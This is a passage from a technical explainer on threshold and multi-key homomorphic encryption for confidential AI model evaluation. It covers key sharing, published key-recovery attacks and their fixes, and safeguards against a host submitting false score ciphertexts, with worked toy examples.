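A 3-out-of-3 rule makes a deadlock more likely, so it doesn't solve the original problem. It would suit a regulator that wants to approve every decryption, because the owner and the evaluator could no longer decrypt anything without the regulator.

In layout A, an owner with valuable weights will probably insist on a rule that always requires its share. It can then still block the release of a bad score, which is what the evaluator wanted to prevent. Layout B allows a better compromise because the weights aren't encrypted, so the last column of the table doesn't matter. The parties can require shares from the evaluator and one other party. The owner then can't block a score by itself, and nobody can read the questions without the evaluator's share, but the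 evaluator can still block a good score.

The neutral body should not depend on either rival for money or computers. If its share sits on the owner's cloud service, the owner may gain access to two shares. A body that serves many evaluations also becomes an attractive target, since a thief with its share needs only one more. The body can reduce this risk by splitting its share between two organisations that must both agree to use it.

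### Three points on a line

Shamir's method, the usual way to build a t-out-of-n rule, hides the secret in a random polynomial. For 2-out-of-3 the polynomial is a straight line,

f(x) = s + c·x (mod q),

where s is the secret key and c is a random slope. The owner gets f(1), the evaluator f(2) and the neutral body f(3). Two points determine the line and therefore its value at zero, which is s. One point reveals nothing, because for every possible s there is a slope that fits it.

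The method divides by 2, which is impossible modulo 1024, so the example now uses the prime q = 1021 and keeps s = 37. With c = 400, the shares are 437 for the owner, 837 for the evaluator and 216 for the neutral body (1237 minus 1021).

| Holders | Coefficients | Reconstruction modulo 1021 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and evaluator | 2 and −1 | 2·437 − 837 = 37 |
| Owner and neutral body | 3/2 and −1/2 | (3·437 − 216)/2 = 1,095/2 = 74/2 = 37 |
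| Evaluator and neutral body | 3 and −2 | 3·837 − 2·216 = 2,079 = 37 |

These multipliers are called Lagrange coefficients. For a larger threshold t, the line becomes a polynomial of degree t − 1, and the coefficient of the holder at point i is the product of j/(j − i) over all other participating points j. Each share is the same size as the key, however many holders there are.

Decryption is linear up to the rounding step, so the holders can apply the same coefficients to their partial decryptions. But the coefficients also multiply the flooding noise in those partial decryptions. Modulo an odd q, the fraction 1/2 is (q + 1)/2. Here q = 1,021, so 1/2 is 511, because 2·511 = 1,022, which is 1 modulo q. Half of a small odd number is therefore close to q/2.

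Suppose the score is again 11, with a = 211 and ciphertext noise e = 3. Modulo 1021, the result ciphertext is (211, 346). The owner's partial decryption is 317 plus noise of 4, or 321, and the neutral body's is 652 plus noise of −3, or 649. Combining them gives

(3·321 − 649)/2 = 314/2 = 157.

Subtracting this from 346 leaves 189, or 3·64 − 3, so the score comes out as 3 instead of 11. The combined flooding noise should have been 7.5, but modulo 1021 it became 518. This happens whenever exactly one of the two noise values is odd, which is half the time. If the neutral body had added noise of −2, the combined noise would have been 7 and the score would have been correct.

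### Decrypting without knowing who else will answer

Passelègue distinguishes asynchronous from synchronous decryption. In asynchronous decryption, a holder sends its partial decryption without knowing who else will respond, and any t of these messages can be combined. In synchronous decryption, the holders know at the start which t of them will take part. The fraction is mainly a problem in the asynchronous setting, because a holder can't know its own coefficient without knowing which others will take part.

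In 2018, Boneh and colleagues proposed one asynchronous remedy, a sharing method whose coefficients are always 0 or 1. This is easy for 2-out-of-3 sharing. The key is split into three pieces, s = x + y + z. The owner holds y and z, the evaluator holds x and z, and the neutral body holds x and y. Each holder lacks a different piece, so any two together have all three. A holder sends a separate partial decryption for each of its pieces, and the recipient adds up one for x, one for y and one for z, without multiplying the noise.

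This also works without a trusted dealer. Each pair of holders can agree on one small random piece, and one of them publishes the matching part of the public key, as in ordinary additive key generation. A rule that always requires the owner is even simpler. The owner holds x, the other two both hold y, and s = x + y.

With three holders, each stores only two pieces, which is trivial, but storage becomes a problem in larger groups. According to Passelègue, the most compact 0/1 method for general thresholds gives each of n holders a number of pieces that grows like n^4.3, which makes it impractical for about 100 holders.

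Boneh and colleagues' other remedy keeps Shamir's small shares and clears the denominators. If the owner and the neutral body both double their noise before adding it, the troublesome pair of coefficients produces 3·4 − (−3) = 15 instead of 7.5, and 707 − 15 = 692 still rounds to 11. For N holders at points 1 to N, multiplying by (N!)² clears every possible denominator. The modulus must grow by a factor of about (N!)³, which adds less than 8 bits for three holders but thousands of bits for several hundred.

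### How cleared denominators leaked the key

In 2024, Cho, Kim and Lee, in *(In)Security of Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption based on Shamir Secret Sharing*, showed that this scheme leaks. In the scheme, the ciphertext noise is also a multiple of (N!)². With three holders, (3!)² = 36, so the noise is 36e, and the owner's flooding noise is 36·d1. Suppose the evaluator combines the owner's message with its own. The owner's coefficient is 2. The evaluator knows the score and its own noise, so it can subtract both, which leaves

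36e − 2·36·d1 = 36·(e − 2·d1).

Dividing by 36 gives e − 2·d1, which is odd exactly when e is odd, so the evaluator learns one bit about e. Wider flooding noise can't prevent this because the noise contributes only an even number.

With three holders, one holder can learn at most the remainder of e modulo 2 or 3 this way. That contradicts the security proof but doesn't reveal the key. In larger groups the coefficients are far larger, and so are the remainders. In 1,000 trials with 100 holders and a threshold of 50, Cho and colleagues found that 49 colluding holders who see one honest message typically learn e modulo a number of about 2^70. If e is smaller than half that number, they know e exactly, and knowing it for enough ciphertexts gives them the key. A stronger version of the attack uses messages from 51 honest holders and works for noise up to roughly 2^140.

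Cho and colleagues also found the mistake in the proof. Boneh and colleagues had left out the Lagrange coefficient on an error term in a step that replaces a real partial decryption with a simulated one.

In theory, this can be fixed by making the ciphertext noise a multiple of (N!)⁴ instead of (N!)². The noise is then also a multiple of whatever factor multiplies the flooding noise, so the remainder is always zero. But existing libraries don't preserve this form. An attacker can take an encrypted bit m, compute m² − m, which is always 0, and add the result to itself K times, where K is the inverse of (N!)⁴ modulo q. The message is still 0, but the noise shrinks from (N!)⁴·e to e, and the first attack works again.

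An owner could refuse to decrypt a grading function with such an odd step in it. But ordinary computations can also break the special form. Passelègue points out that CKKS rounds its ciphertexts during multiplication, and the rounding errors aren't multiples of any useful value. Cho and colleagues recommend refreshing the noise after every addition, by bootstrapping or by switching to another modulus, and acknowledge that this would slow almost every application considerably.

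### Better points

*Asynchronous Lagrange-Based Threshold FHE with Smaller Modulus Overhead* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids the special form. The server computes with an ordinary FHE scheme, and the holders apply the extra factors only when they decrypt. The scheme also uses powers of the polynomial variable x as the points for the shares, instead of the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on.

With three holders, the Lagrange coefficients can be worked out by hand. In the polynomial versions of FHE, x^N equals −1, where N is now the number of coefficients, so x^(N/2) squares to −1 and behaves like the imaginary unit i. If the owner is at 1, the evaluator at i and the neutral body at −1, the Lagrange coefficients are 1/2 and 1/2 for the owner and the neutral body, and (1 − i)/2 and (1 + i)/2 for either of the other pairs. Every denominator is 2, so the fractions disappear if each holder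 doubles both its share's contribution and its noise.

The leak disappears too. When the evaluator combines the owner's message with its own and subtracts what it knows, it is left with

2e − (1 − i)·d1 = (1 − i)·((1 + i)·e − d1),

because (1 − i)(1 + i) = 2. The factor in front of d1 divides the whole expression, so there is no remainder to read. The flooding noise only has to hide (1 + i)·e, which is at most twice as large as e. Multiplying by i merely moves coefficients around and changes some signs, so the combined flooding noise at most doubles as well. Together this costs two extra bits of modulus. The recipient gets twice the score and halves it, which requires an odd plaintext modulus.

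The choice of points matters much more for large groups. The scheme in *Threshold FHE with Efficient Asynchronous Decryption* (Brakerski, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) needs ¾·n + t extra bits, or about 4 bits for 2-out-of-3. Passelègue, who worked on the 2026 scheme, compares the extra modulus bits needed for 512 holders.

| Scheme | t = 12 | t = 256 | t = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boneh and colleagues (2018), by the 2026 bound | 7,918 | 9,016 | 8,404 |
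| Brakerski and colleagues | 396 | 640 | 884 |
| Kim and colleagues | 81 | 438 | 86 |

These bits are in addition to those needed for flooding. The overhead in the 2026 scheme is largest when half of the holders must take part, at about 0.84 bits per holder. A group can sometimes move away from that peak by adding virtual holders whose shares are public. This raises the threshold and the number of holders by the same amount, so the same number of real holders must still take part.

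Brakerski and colleagues also describe a version whose overhead doesn't grow with the number of holders, but it relies on a second encryption scheme that a quantum computer could break. Their work may also be useful for evaluations because it lets the holders prepare the zero-knowledge proofs against cheating before anyone has chosen the inputs or the computation, so the proofs don't delay the score.

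Chang and Li keep the Lagrange coefficients from multiplying the noise. In the schemes above, a holder adds its noise to its partial decryption, and the sum is then multiplied by the Lagrange coefficient. Chang and Li's holders instead encrypt the partial decryption and the noise separately, under an additional scheme that can add ciphertexts and multiply them by known numbers. Once the aggregator knows which holders responded, it multiplies only the partial decryptions by their coefficients and adds the noise unchanged. Any t holders, not necessarily the ones who responded earlier, then jointly decrypt the total, which is the noisy value that ordinary flooding would have produced.

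With 1,000 parties, this method was 3.8 to 15.4 times faster than earlier methods that also don't fix the participants in advance. It requires a second step of communication and protects only against parties who follow the protocol. Three key holders would gain little, because the method saves on work that grows with the square of the number of parties.

### Naming the participants first

If the holders know who will take part, each can multiply its share by the right coefficient before adding noise. The owner sends 2·a·s1 + d when its partner is the evaluator and (3/2)·a·s1 + d′ when its partner is the neutral body. The recipient only adds up the messages, so the coefficients don't multiply the noise and the modulus needs no extra bits for them. The scheme by Mouchet, Bertrand and Hubaux that adds Shamir sharing to additive keys works this way, as does Helium, a system for computing with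 parties that come and go, which Mouchet and other colleagues presented in 2024.

*On Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Synchronized Decryptors* (Colin de Verdière, Passelègue and Stehlé, January 2026) presents efficient key-recovery attacks on both. The weakness appears when a holder helps decrypt the same ciphertext twice, with different partners. This will eventually happen. If the evaluator stops responding after the owner has sent its message, the owner will turn to the neutral body, which holds the third share for this situation, and send another message.

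The toy example shows how two answers leak more than one. The owner's product a·s1 is 317. For the evaluator, it sends 2·317 + 4 = 638. For the neutral body, it sends (3/2)·317 − 3, which is 983 modulo 1021. Suppose the evaluator sees both messages. It multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 4 and subtracts:

3·638 − 4·983 = −2,018 = 24 (mod 1021).

The key share cancels because 3·2 = 4·(3/2), leaving 3d − 4d′, which contains only flooding noise. Since 24 is a multiple of 4, d must be too. The evaluator also knows from its own decryption that e − d = −1. The ciphertext noise e is therefore −5, −1, 3, 7 or another number in that series, and the flooding no longer hides it properly.

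With three holders at these points, that comes to two bits per coefficient. In a larger group, a holder can belong to many sets, and each new answer adds another equation about the same product. According to Passelègue, Mouchet's schemes had no formal security definition for the synchronous setting, so nobody had checked what happens when the set changes. Colin de Verdière and colleagues give two definitions. The weaker one allows any t answers to reveal the message, even if the holders made them for different sets, and both attacked schemes fail even this one. The stronger one requires that answers reveal nothing unless everyone in the named set has responded.

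Their repair adds a pseudorandom mask to every answer. Each pair of holders shares secret keys for a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the keys. The function takes the ciphertext and the names of the participants as inputs. When the owner and the evaluator decrypt together, the owner adds the output r to its message and the evaluator subtracts r from its message, so the masks cancel in the sum. For the same ciphertext, the owner and the neutral body use an unrelated number r′. With r′ = 600, the owner's second message becomes 983 + 600, or 562 modulo 1021. The evaluator doesn't know r′, so it can't form the equation that removed the key share.

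In larger sets, each holder adds one such mask for every other participant, and the masks cancel once everyone has answered. Colin de Verdière and colleagues prove that this meets the stronger definition. Passelègue estimates that each of three holders would store 64 more bytes of keys and spend about 6 milliseconds generating masks. The holders still need to add the full flooding noise.

The masks also give the owner more control, because a partial decryption made with them works only for the partner the owner named. In an asynchronous scheme, a partial decryption that the owner sends to the evaluator also works for the neutral body.

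### Is Lattigo affected?

Lattigo's t-out-of-n decryption is the original implementation of the scheme by Mouchet, Bertrand and Hubaux, so the attack concerns it directly. The outline by Alexandru and colleagues, whose team includes Mouchet and other Lattigo developers, appeared 13 days after Colin de Verdière and colleagues submitted their paper. It lists t-out-of-n decryption as a supported feature of both Lattigo and OpenFHE and doesn't discuss the attack. The team plans to supplement the existing code with new threshold schemes that remove the noise by the method of Zyskind and colleagues, for both n-out-of-n and t-out-of-n rules with up to 64 holders. These schemes were still in development.

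Anyone using Lattigo with three holders should therefore check whether its current release masks partial decryptions. If it doesn't, the parties can avoid Shamir sharing and run the library's additive protocol with the pieces x, y and z as its three members, each piece held by two of the real parties. A change of partner then does no special harm, because a second answer for the same piece repeats the same product with fresh noise, and the parties can allow for that when they set the width of the flooding noise.

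## How does multi-key encryption differ from a shared key?

With a shared key, the holders have to find one another and make the key together before anyone can encrypt. An evaluator that tests five owners' models under five joint keys has to help set up five keys and encrypt its questions five times. Multi-key FHE avoids this because each party encrypts under its own key pair and the server combines the ciphertexts during the computation.

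*On-the-Fly Multiparty Computation on the Cloud via Multikey Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (López-Alt, Tromer and Vaikuntanathan, 2014) gives the full version of a 2012 proposal. Users upload encrypted data without knowing who else will take part. The server later picks a function and a set of users, and computes while they are all offline. Those users then approve the function and the other participants by agreeing to decrypt.

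The scheme uses NTRU, a lattice-based encryption method from the 1990s. Each party has a small odd secret f and encrypts a bit m as a number c for which f·c modulo q is small, and odd only if m = 1. For example, if q = 1021, f1 = 3 and f2 = 5, then 344 encrypts a 1 under the first secret, because 3·344 is 11 modulo 1021, and 614 encrypts a 1 under the second, because 5·614 is 7. The server multiplies the ciphertexts and gets 890. Multiplying this by either secret alone gives a large, meaningless number, but multiplying it by both gives 15·890, which is 77, or 11·7. This is small and odd, so the product of the two bits is 1.

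The security of this scheme depends on an assumption about NTRU that *Multi-Key FHE from LWE, Revisited* (Peikert and Shiehian, 2016) calls somewhat nonstandard. Later schemes went back to learning with errors, but the first of them could encrypt only one bit per ciphertext, and each ciphertext was huge. *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic for one training round of a small neural network at 33 gigabytes with such a scheme, compared with 7 megabytes with a newer one from 2019.

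### One part for each key

That newer scheme, from *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts* by Chen, Dai and colleagues, works for both BFV and CKKS. All parties use the same public random a. The toy example uses a = 395, q = 1024 and Δ = 64. The owner keeps its secret s1 = 1 and public key 631 from the example on key generation. The evaluator draws s2 = −1 with noise −1 and publishes 394 as its public key.

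Suppose the owner encrypts 3 as (824, 396). It could decrypt this alone, since 824 + 396·1 is 196 modulo 1024, or 3·64 + 4. The evaluator encrypts 8 as (120, 630), which gives 120 − 630 = 514 modulo 1024, or 8·64 + 2. Before adding the two, the server puts a zero in the place that belongs to the other party's key:

(824, 396, 0) + (120, 0, 630) = (944, 396, 630).

A two-party ciphertext (c0, c1, c2) decrypts as c0 + c1·s1 + c2·s2. Here this is 944 + 396 − 630 = 710, or 11·64 + 6, so the sum is 11. The evaluator didn't need to know whose key would be used alongside its own, so the server could later pad the same ciphertext, (120, 630), for a different owner.

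Multiplication takes more work. The product

(c0 + c1·s1 + c2·s2)(d0 + d1·s1 + d2·s2)

has nine terms, some of which contain s1², s1·s2 or s2². For k keys, the number of terms is (k + 1)², and without relinearisation it would grow again with every further multiplication. The difficult term is again s1·s2, which takes two rounds of messages with a shared key. Chen and colleagues' parties publish enough in advance for the server to deal with it alone.

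Party 1 draws another small random number r and publishes three values, here without the scaling that keeps the noise small in the real scheme:

- p and p′, chosen so that p + p′·s1 ≈ r
- t ≈ r·a + s1.

Party 2 has already published its public key b2 ≈ −a·s2. Suppose the server has to replace a term c·s1·s2. It computes c·b2·p, c·b2·p′ and c·t, and adds them to the parts of the ciphertext that go with 1, s1 and s2. On decryption they contribute

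c·b2·(p + p′·s1) + c·t·s2 ≈ c·b2·r + c·r·a·s2 + c·s1·s2.

Since a·s2 ≈ −b2, the first two terms cancel and c·s1·s2 remains. The ciphertext is back to three parts, and neither party had to be online. The cancellation works only if both used the same a, so the parties must agree on a public random string. *Multi-key Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Interactive Setup in the Plain Model* (Min, Park and Song, 2026) presents the first scheme based on the polynomial version of LWE that doesn't need this string. That is only a small benefit to organisations that can produce the string by hashing an agreed sentence.

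### How the work grows

Chen and colleagues timed their scheme on one processor thread of a laptop. The figures below are for CKKS with 16,384 coefficients and a 438-bit modulus.

| Keys | Parts per ciphertext | Terms to relinearise | Multiplication | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 59 ms | 24 ms |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 165 ms | 49 ms |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 521 ms | 95 ms |
| 8 | 9 | 36 | 1,845 ms | 193 ms |

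Ciphertext size and the computation needed for a rotation grow in proportion to the number of keys. The computation needed for a multiplication grew nearly with the square of that number until *Asymptotically Faster Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption from Homomorphic Gadget Decomposition* (2023), by Kim, Kwak and colleagues, reduced this growth to linear as well. A shared key avoids this growth because its ciphertexts have two parts no matter how many parties hold shares.

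Chen and colleagues also ran a tiny version of layout A, with the model and the input encrypted under different keys. The model recognised handwritten digits and had about 55,000 weights, which took up 18.5 megabytes once encrypted. Classifying one image took 1.8 seconds, and the accuracy was 98.4%, the same as without encryption. The network was small enough to run without bootstrapping, which a deep network would need.

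Bootstrapping accounts for most of the computation in TFHE, and several groups have tried to speed it up for many keys. Klemsa, Önen and Akın (2023) designed a variant whose running time is linear in the number of parties, and tested parameters for up to 128 of them. According to *HERDS* (Xiang, Min and colleagues, 2025; presented at EUROCRYPT 2026), the best earlier bootstrapping took about d·k·n operations, where k is the number of keys, n is the length of each key, and d is the number of pieces into which the scheme cuts large numbers to limit noise. Since d usually grows with k, the number of operations grew roughly with the square of the number of keys. HERDS removes the factor d by processing each party's key separately and then merging the results.

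With 16 keys, HERDS is 3.3 and 7.2 times faster on an ordinary processor than two schemes from 2024, and a graphics card speeds it up by another factor of 195. The "sublinear" in its title refers to √(k·n), the running time if enough processors work in parallel. The total work is still proportional to the number of keys, k, so two keys should take about twice as much work as one. This is no worse than the simplest shared key for TFHE, which also doubles the number of bootstrapping steps; only a jointly generated standard key avoids the doubling.

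### Encrypting the test set once

According to *Collaborative Homomorphic Computation on Data Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2019), a group of model owners that serves P clients with shared keys needs P joint keys, and each owner has to supply P encrypted copies of its model. Similarly, if ten evaluators each test 20 models in layout A, shared keys require 200 key-generation ceremonies and 200 encrypted model copies. With multi-key encryption, the 30 organisations make one key pair each, and they need 20 encrypted models and ten encrypted test sets.

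Reuse also makes the scores easier to compare. An evaluator can publish its encrypted test set before any owner signs up. Each owner can then check that its model is tested on the same ciphertexts as everybody else's, so the evaluator can't secretly give a rival easier questions. With a new joint key for each owner, the ciphertexts would differ, and the evaluator would have to prove that they contained the same questions.

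The parties have to agree on the modulus and the polynomial length as well as *a*. If a later model needs a deeper computation than these allow, the evaluator has to encrypt its questions again.

Using one key everywhere also weakens its security faster, because the small leaks that flooding allows add up over all the releases that involve the key. An evaluator that releases 50 scores for each of 20 owners has to choose enough noise for 1,000 releases, whereas a separate joint key for each owner would need enough for only 50. If the total leak grows in proportion to the number of releases, the single key needs a little over four extra bits of noise.

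### Decryption still takes everyone

With multi-key encryption, every party whose ciphertext went into a result has to help decrypt it, so the owner and the evaluator can each block a score, as under a 2-out-of-2 rule. Multi-key encryption by itself has no equivalent of a 2-out-of-3 rule, because no other party holds a piece of the owner's key.

López-Alt and colleagues prove that no scheme can avoid this interaction. If a server could decrypt results without the parties' help, it could keep one party's encrypted input, substitute made-up inputs for the others and read as many results as it liked. A model owner that ran such a server could test a series of doctored models on the encrypted test set until it had worked out the questions. López-Alt and colleagues also show that a scheme without interaction would make it possible to scramble any program so that people could run it but learn nothing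 beyond its outputs, which earlier work had proved impossible in general.

For joint decryption, Chen and colleagues suggest noise flooding, with each party decrypting its own part of the ciphertext. They don't say how wide the noise should be, so the parties have to calculate it from the smudging bound. Alternatively, the parties could remove the noise with the exact rounding protocol, which starts from shares of the noisy value. In the example, c0 + c1·s1 and c2·s2 are already such shares. HERDS has its own decryption protocol, which keeps the noise small enough that the parameters don't have to grow.

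### A leak when the server only adds

Wu and colleagues found that Chen and colleagues' joint decryption can reveal the parties' inputs. In the toy sum (944, 396, 630), the middle part is unchanged from the owner's original ciphertext, (824, 396). To decrypt the sum, the owner sends 396·1 plus noise. Anyone who kept the original ciphertext can add 824 to this and get 196 plus noise, which rounds to the owner's input, 3. This attack doesn't work with a shared key, because addition merges the second parts of all the ciphertexts, and each party multiplies its share only by the merged number.

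In Wu and colleagues' description, the parties add only ordinary small noise. Flooding wouldn't fix the leak, because noise small enough for the total to round correctly also lets a single input round correctly. If the owner adds noise of 20, the eavesdropper gets 216, or 3·64 + 24, and still reads 3.

This leak matters when three or more parties take part, or when an outsider collects the messages. If only an owner and an evaluator add two numbers, each can already work out the other's number by subtracting its own from the sum. Wu and colleagues consider federated learning, in which many clients train a model together and a server should see only the sum of their updates. If five owners agreed to publish only their average score, whoever combined their partial decryptions could likewise read all five scores.

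Wu and colleagues demonstrate the leak only for sums. When the server multiplies ciphertexts under different keys, it mixes material from both parties into every part of the result, so adding back the original 824 no longer reveals anything. A model test in layout A multiplies weights by questions from the start, so this attack doesn't apply to it directly.

Their repair adds masks that cancel in the sum. Each party draws a small random number r, encrypts it and sends it to the server. The server uses these encrypted numbers and the public keys to add a mask of (r1 + r2)(b2 − b1) to the owner's side of the sum and subtract it from the evaluator's. In the example, b2 − b1 = 394 − 631 = −237, so if both random numbers are 1, the mask is −474. Apart from some extra noise, the eavesdropper now gets 196 − 474, or 746 modulo 1024, which rounds to 12 instead of 3. The evaluator's side becomes 514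 + 474 = 988, and the two sides still add up to 710 modulo 1024.

Wu and colleagues report that their repair less than doubles time and traffic. That is true of the larger network they tested, where traffic per training round rises from 76.5 to 139.5 megabytes, but for the smaller one it more than doubles, from 7 to 16 megabytes. Their security proof covers only parties who follow the protocol. The repaired scheme still adds too little noise to the partial decryptions to stop the key-recovery attacks on shared results, so the parties would also have to use noise flooding.

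For a plain average, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues offer a simpler protocol. Each party encrypts under its own secret key, and the protocol cancels the ciphertext noise during decryption, so the smudging noise can be as small as the noise in a fresh ciphertext. The protocol can only compute averages.

### Groups that act as one key

Mouchet describes the choice as one between a fixed group with compact ciphertexts and an open group with ciphertexts that grow. Multi-group encryption combines the two. In Kwak, Lee and colleagues (2021), *A General Framework of Homomorphic Encryption for Multiple Parties with Non-Interactive Key-Aggregation*, the members of a group make a joint key, and the server can compute with ciphertexts from several groups. A ciphertext has one part for each group instead of one for each party. If three evaluators with secrets s1, s2 and s3 form a group and the owner has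 the secret s4, a result decrypts as

c0 + c1·(s1 + s2 + s3) + c2·s4.

This has three parts, whereas four separate keys would need five. In Kwak and colleagues' scheme, members don't have to exchange messages to make the joint key. Each member publishes its contribution once, and anyone can combine the contributions.

If a group adds up its members' published keys, the last member to publish can again use the subtraction attack, which separate keys prevent. Groups whose members may cheat therefore need proofs that every contribution is well formed. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2024) designed practical proofs for multi-group schemes, covering both the public keys and the ciphertexts.

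### Choosing between them

For one owner and one evaluator, the choice depends on the layout. A shared key is clearly better in layout A, where nearly every ciphertext involves both parties from the first layer of the model onwards. By Chen and colleagues' timings, a second key makes rotations take twice as long and CKKS multiplications 2.8 times as long, so a test that takes ten hours under a shared key would take 20 to 28 hours. In return, multi-key encryption avoids a key ceremony that takes seconds or minutes.

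In layout B the parties can get joint control without the slowdown. The owner's weights aren't encrypted, so the owner can run the whole test under the evaluator's key alone. At the end, the owner adds an encryption of zero under its own key to the result. Suppose the result is (120, 630), a score of 8, and the owner's encryption of zero is (632, 396). The owner sends the evaluator (752, 396, 630). If the evaluator decrypts this alone, it gets 752 − 630 = 122, which rounds to a score of 2. Adding the owner's 396 gives 518, or 8·64 + 6, which rounds to the correct score of 8. The owner kept the original result but can't read it without the evaluator's help, so each side needs the other. Only the last addition involves two keys, and the parties never have to make a joint key.

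An evaluator working with several owners can use the same method in layout B, with a single encrypted test set for all of them. In layout A, separate joint keys still need less computation. Five key ceremonies and five encryptions of the questions take little time compared with five multi-key runs, each more than twice as long as a run under a joint key. Multi-key encryption is worth the extra computation if the evaluator wants to fix its test set publicly in advance, or if many evaluators want to test the same encrypted models.

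Multi-group encryption is best suited to a standing group of states. Suppose five states regularly test models from different companies. The group's membership rarely changes, so the states can carefully make one joint key and keep it, while each company uses its own key. If the five states and a company all used separate keys, a ciphertext would have seven parts, and a multiplication in Chen and colleagues' scheme would take between 521 and 1,845 milliseconds. With the states as one group, the ciphertext has three parts, and a multiplication should take about as long as with two keys, or 165 milliseconds.

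The states could also share their group key under a 3-out-of-5 rule, so that one absent government can't block a score. That should work because the group's partial decryption is linear in its key, but the group would need the same protection against changing partners as any other t-out-of-n scheme. Even all five states together couldn't decrypt a company's weights, because the company encrypts them under its own key. If all six parties shared one key under a t-out-of-n rule, a large enough coalition of states could decrypt them. The company can still veto any score, though, which the states would have to address by contract or by law.

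## Does a split key ensure that only approved scores leave?

A split key prevents the owner and the evaluator from decrypting anything alone. It doesn't guarantee that the ciphertext they decrypt together contains the agreed score, or that both of them receive the result. Each of these guarantees needs its own safeguards. Even a genuine score that reaches both parties reveals some information about the model and the questions, and this information accumulates over many tests.

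### Passing off a secret as a score

The parties who help to decrypt a ciphertext cannot tell from it what it contains. A cheating host can therefore submit an encrypted test question, or in layout A an encrypted weight, and claim that it is the score.

In the toy example with the joint key 37, suppose that (90, 390) encrypts the number 2, the correct option for one of the evaluator's multiple-choice questions. A host working for the owner adds a fresh encryption of zero, (100, 629), and presents the sum, (190, 1019), as the result ciphertext. The evaluator finds no match among the ciphertexts it sent, so it helps decrypt the sum. The partial decryptions are 792 and 94, and subtracting both from 1019 leaves 133, or 2·64 + 5. The evaluator records a score of 2, and the owner learns the correct option.

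With polynomial ciphertexts, one substitution could reveal thousands of values. The share holders can prevent this by extracting a single coefficient themselves before they decrypt, which requires no secret. But a host can still hide data in one number. For example, the answers to four questions with four options each have 256 possible combinations, so the host can encode them as a number from 0 to 255 and add 600 to get a plausible score for a test with 1,000 questions.

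### Running the test twice

In layout A, where the weights are encrypted too, the parties can catch a substitution by repeating the computation, which Stehlé describes as public. A full check has four steps.

1. Both parties record hashes of the encrypted weights, the encrypted questions and answers, the evaluation key and the program.
2. Each party runs the program on its own machine, or on one it trusts.
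3. They exchange hashes of their result ciphertexts.
4. They compute partial decryptions only if the hashes match.

The false result (190, 1019) would fail at step 4. If the hashes differ, the parties can find out who is wrong without a third full run. They compare hashes of an intermediate result halfway through the run, then halfway through the part where the difference must have arisen, and so on. In a run with 1,000 steps, they need about ten comparisons to find the first step they disagree on, and a neutral body has to repeat only that step.

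Checking a random sample of steps takes less computation but is much weaker. A substitution needs only one false step, so a party that repeats 100 of 1,000 steps has a 10% chance of catching it.

According to *Coprocessor*, several operators independently run each homomorphic operation for Zama's encrypted blockchain and publish hashes of the resulting ciphertexts. The system accepts the majority's version. If the only operators are an owner and an evaluator, a majority requires both to agree.

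Repetition works only if the same inputs always give the same ciphertext, but Smart explains that a strong form of IND-CPA-D security requires the server to randomise the ciphertexts before computing on them. He reports that Zama can do both for TFHE in the random oracle model, which treats a hash function as perfectly random. A hash of the inputs can supply numbers that look random but are the same for everybody. Passelègue and Stehlé's double-flood-and-round method doesn't allow this, because the parties must not know the server's random choices. They could check the computation only up to the point where the server makes those choices.

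Repeating the computation also doesn't detect dishonest inputs. Suppose each position in a ciphertext handles one question, and the evaluator has already published its encrypted answer key. The owner can add an encryption of zero to the key and submit the result as part of its model's last layer. The model then outputs the correct answers, although the owner can't read any of them, and both parties compute the same excellent score.

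Smart's remedy is a zero-knowledge proof that whoever submits a ciphertext knows what it contains. Zama's version takes about half a second to produce on a 16-core laptop and 45 milliseconds to check. For a first test, the parties could instead exchange hashes of all their encrypted inputs before revealing any of them. In a second test with the same weights, the evaluator would already have the encrypted weights when it chose its new questions, so it would have to provide proofs.

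### When only the owner can compute

In layout B, the owner runs its unencrypted model on encrypted questions, and the evaluator can't repeat the run without the weights. The owner can even skip the run, encrypt the number 950 under the joint public key, and submit that as the score.

An evaluator can catch such crude fraud with control tests. It submits the same questions twice, once with the right answers and once with wrong ones, both freshly encrypted. A genuine run should give a low score for the second version. The owner can't tell the versions apart, so a made-up 950 would stand out. Control tests double the computation and don't stop an owner from running a better model than the one it sells.

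The evaluator can also limit what a false result reveals by doing the last step itself. In TFHE, a single bootstrapping can apply a lookup table to a message of up to 10 bits. If the evaluator uses this table to convert the score to a pass or fail before the joint decryption, the owner learns at most one bit, whatever it submitted. The owner can check this short step by repeating it.

Proofs that the server ran the correct computation would be a stronger defence, but those in *Laminate* (Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) multiply the server's work by 10 to 33. The proof system in *Succinctly Verifiable Computation over Additively-Homomorphically Encrypted Data* (2026) does cover secret inputs like the owner's weights, but it works only if the server never multiplies two encrypted values, and language models require such multiplications in every attention layer.

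No layout by itself shows that the tested model is the one customers use. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an owner could swap versions between the test and the release, and suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier. In layout A, a hash of the encrypted weights could serve as this identifier and would show that two tests used the same model. Linking the hash to the model customers use would require a further proof, which Bucknall and colleagues expect only in the longer term.

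### How Zama decides what to decrypt

Zama's main network launched in January 2026 and, by Smart's figures, had carried out 33,522 threshold decryptions by the 26th. Each required a decision about whether the person asking was entitled to the value.

Programs on the blockchain refer to each ciphertext by an identifier. Zama's *Access Control List* describes a register that lists, for each identifier, who may use or decrypt the ciphertext. A program can grant access permanently, for a single transaction, or to everybody. Zama's *Gateway* describes a separate blockchain that checks its own copy of the register before it sends a decryption request to the 13 key holders. Zama's *KMS* gives 9 as an example of how many must take part. The key holders sign the result so that others can check where it came from.

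The system derives each result's identifier from the operation that produced it. Permission therefore applies to the output of a particular computation, and a host can't simply attach that permission to another ciphertext. The requests are also public, and Zama argues that this lets anyone check them against the rules.

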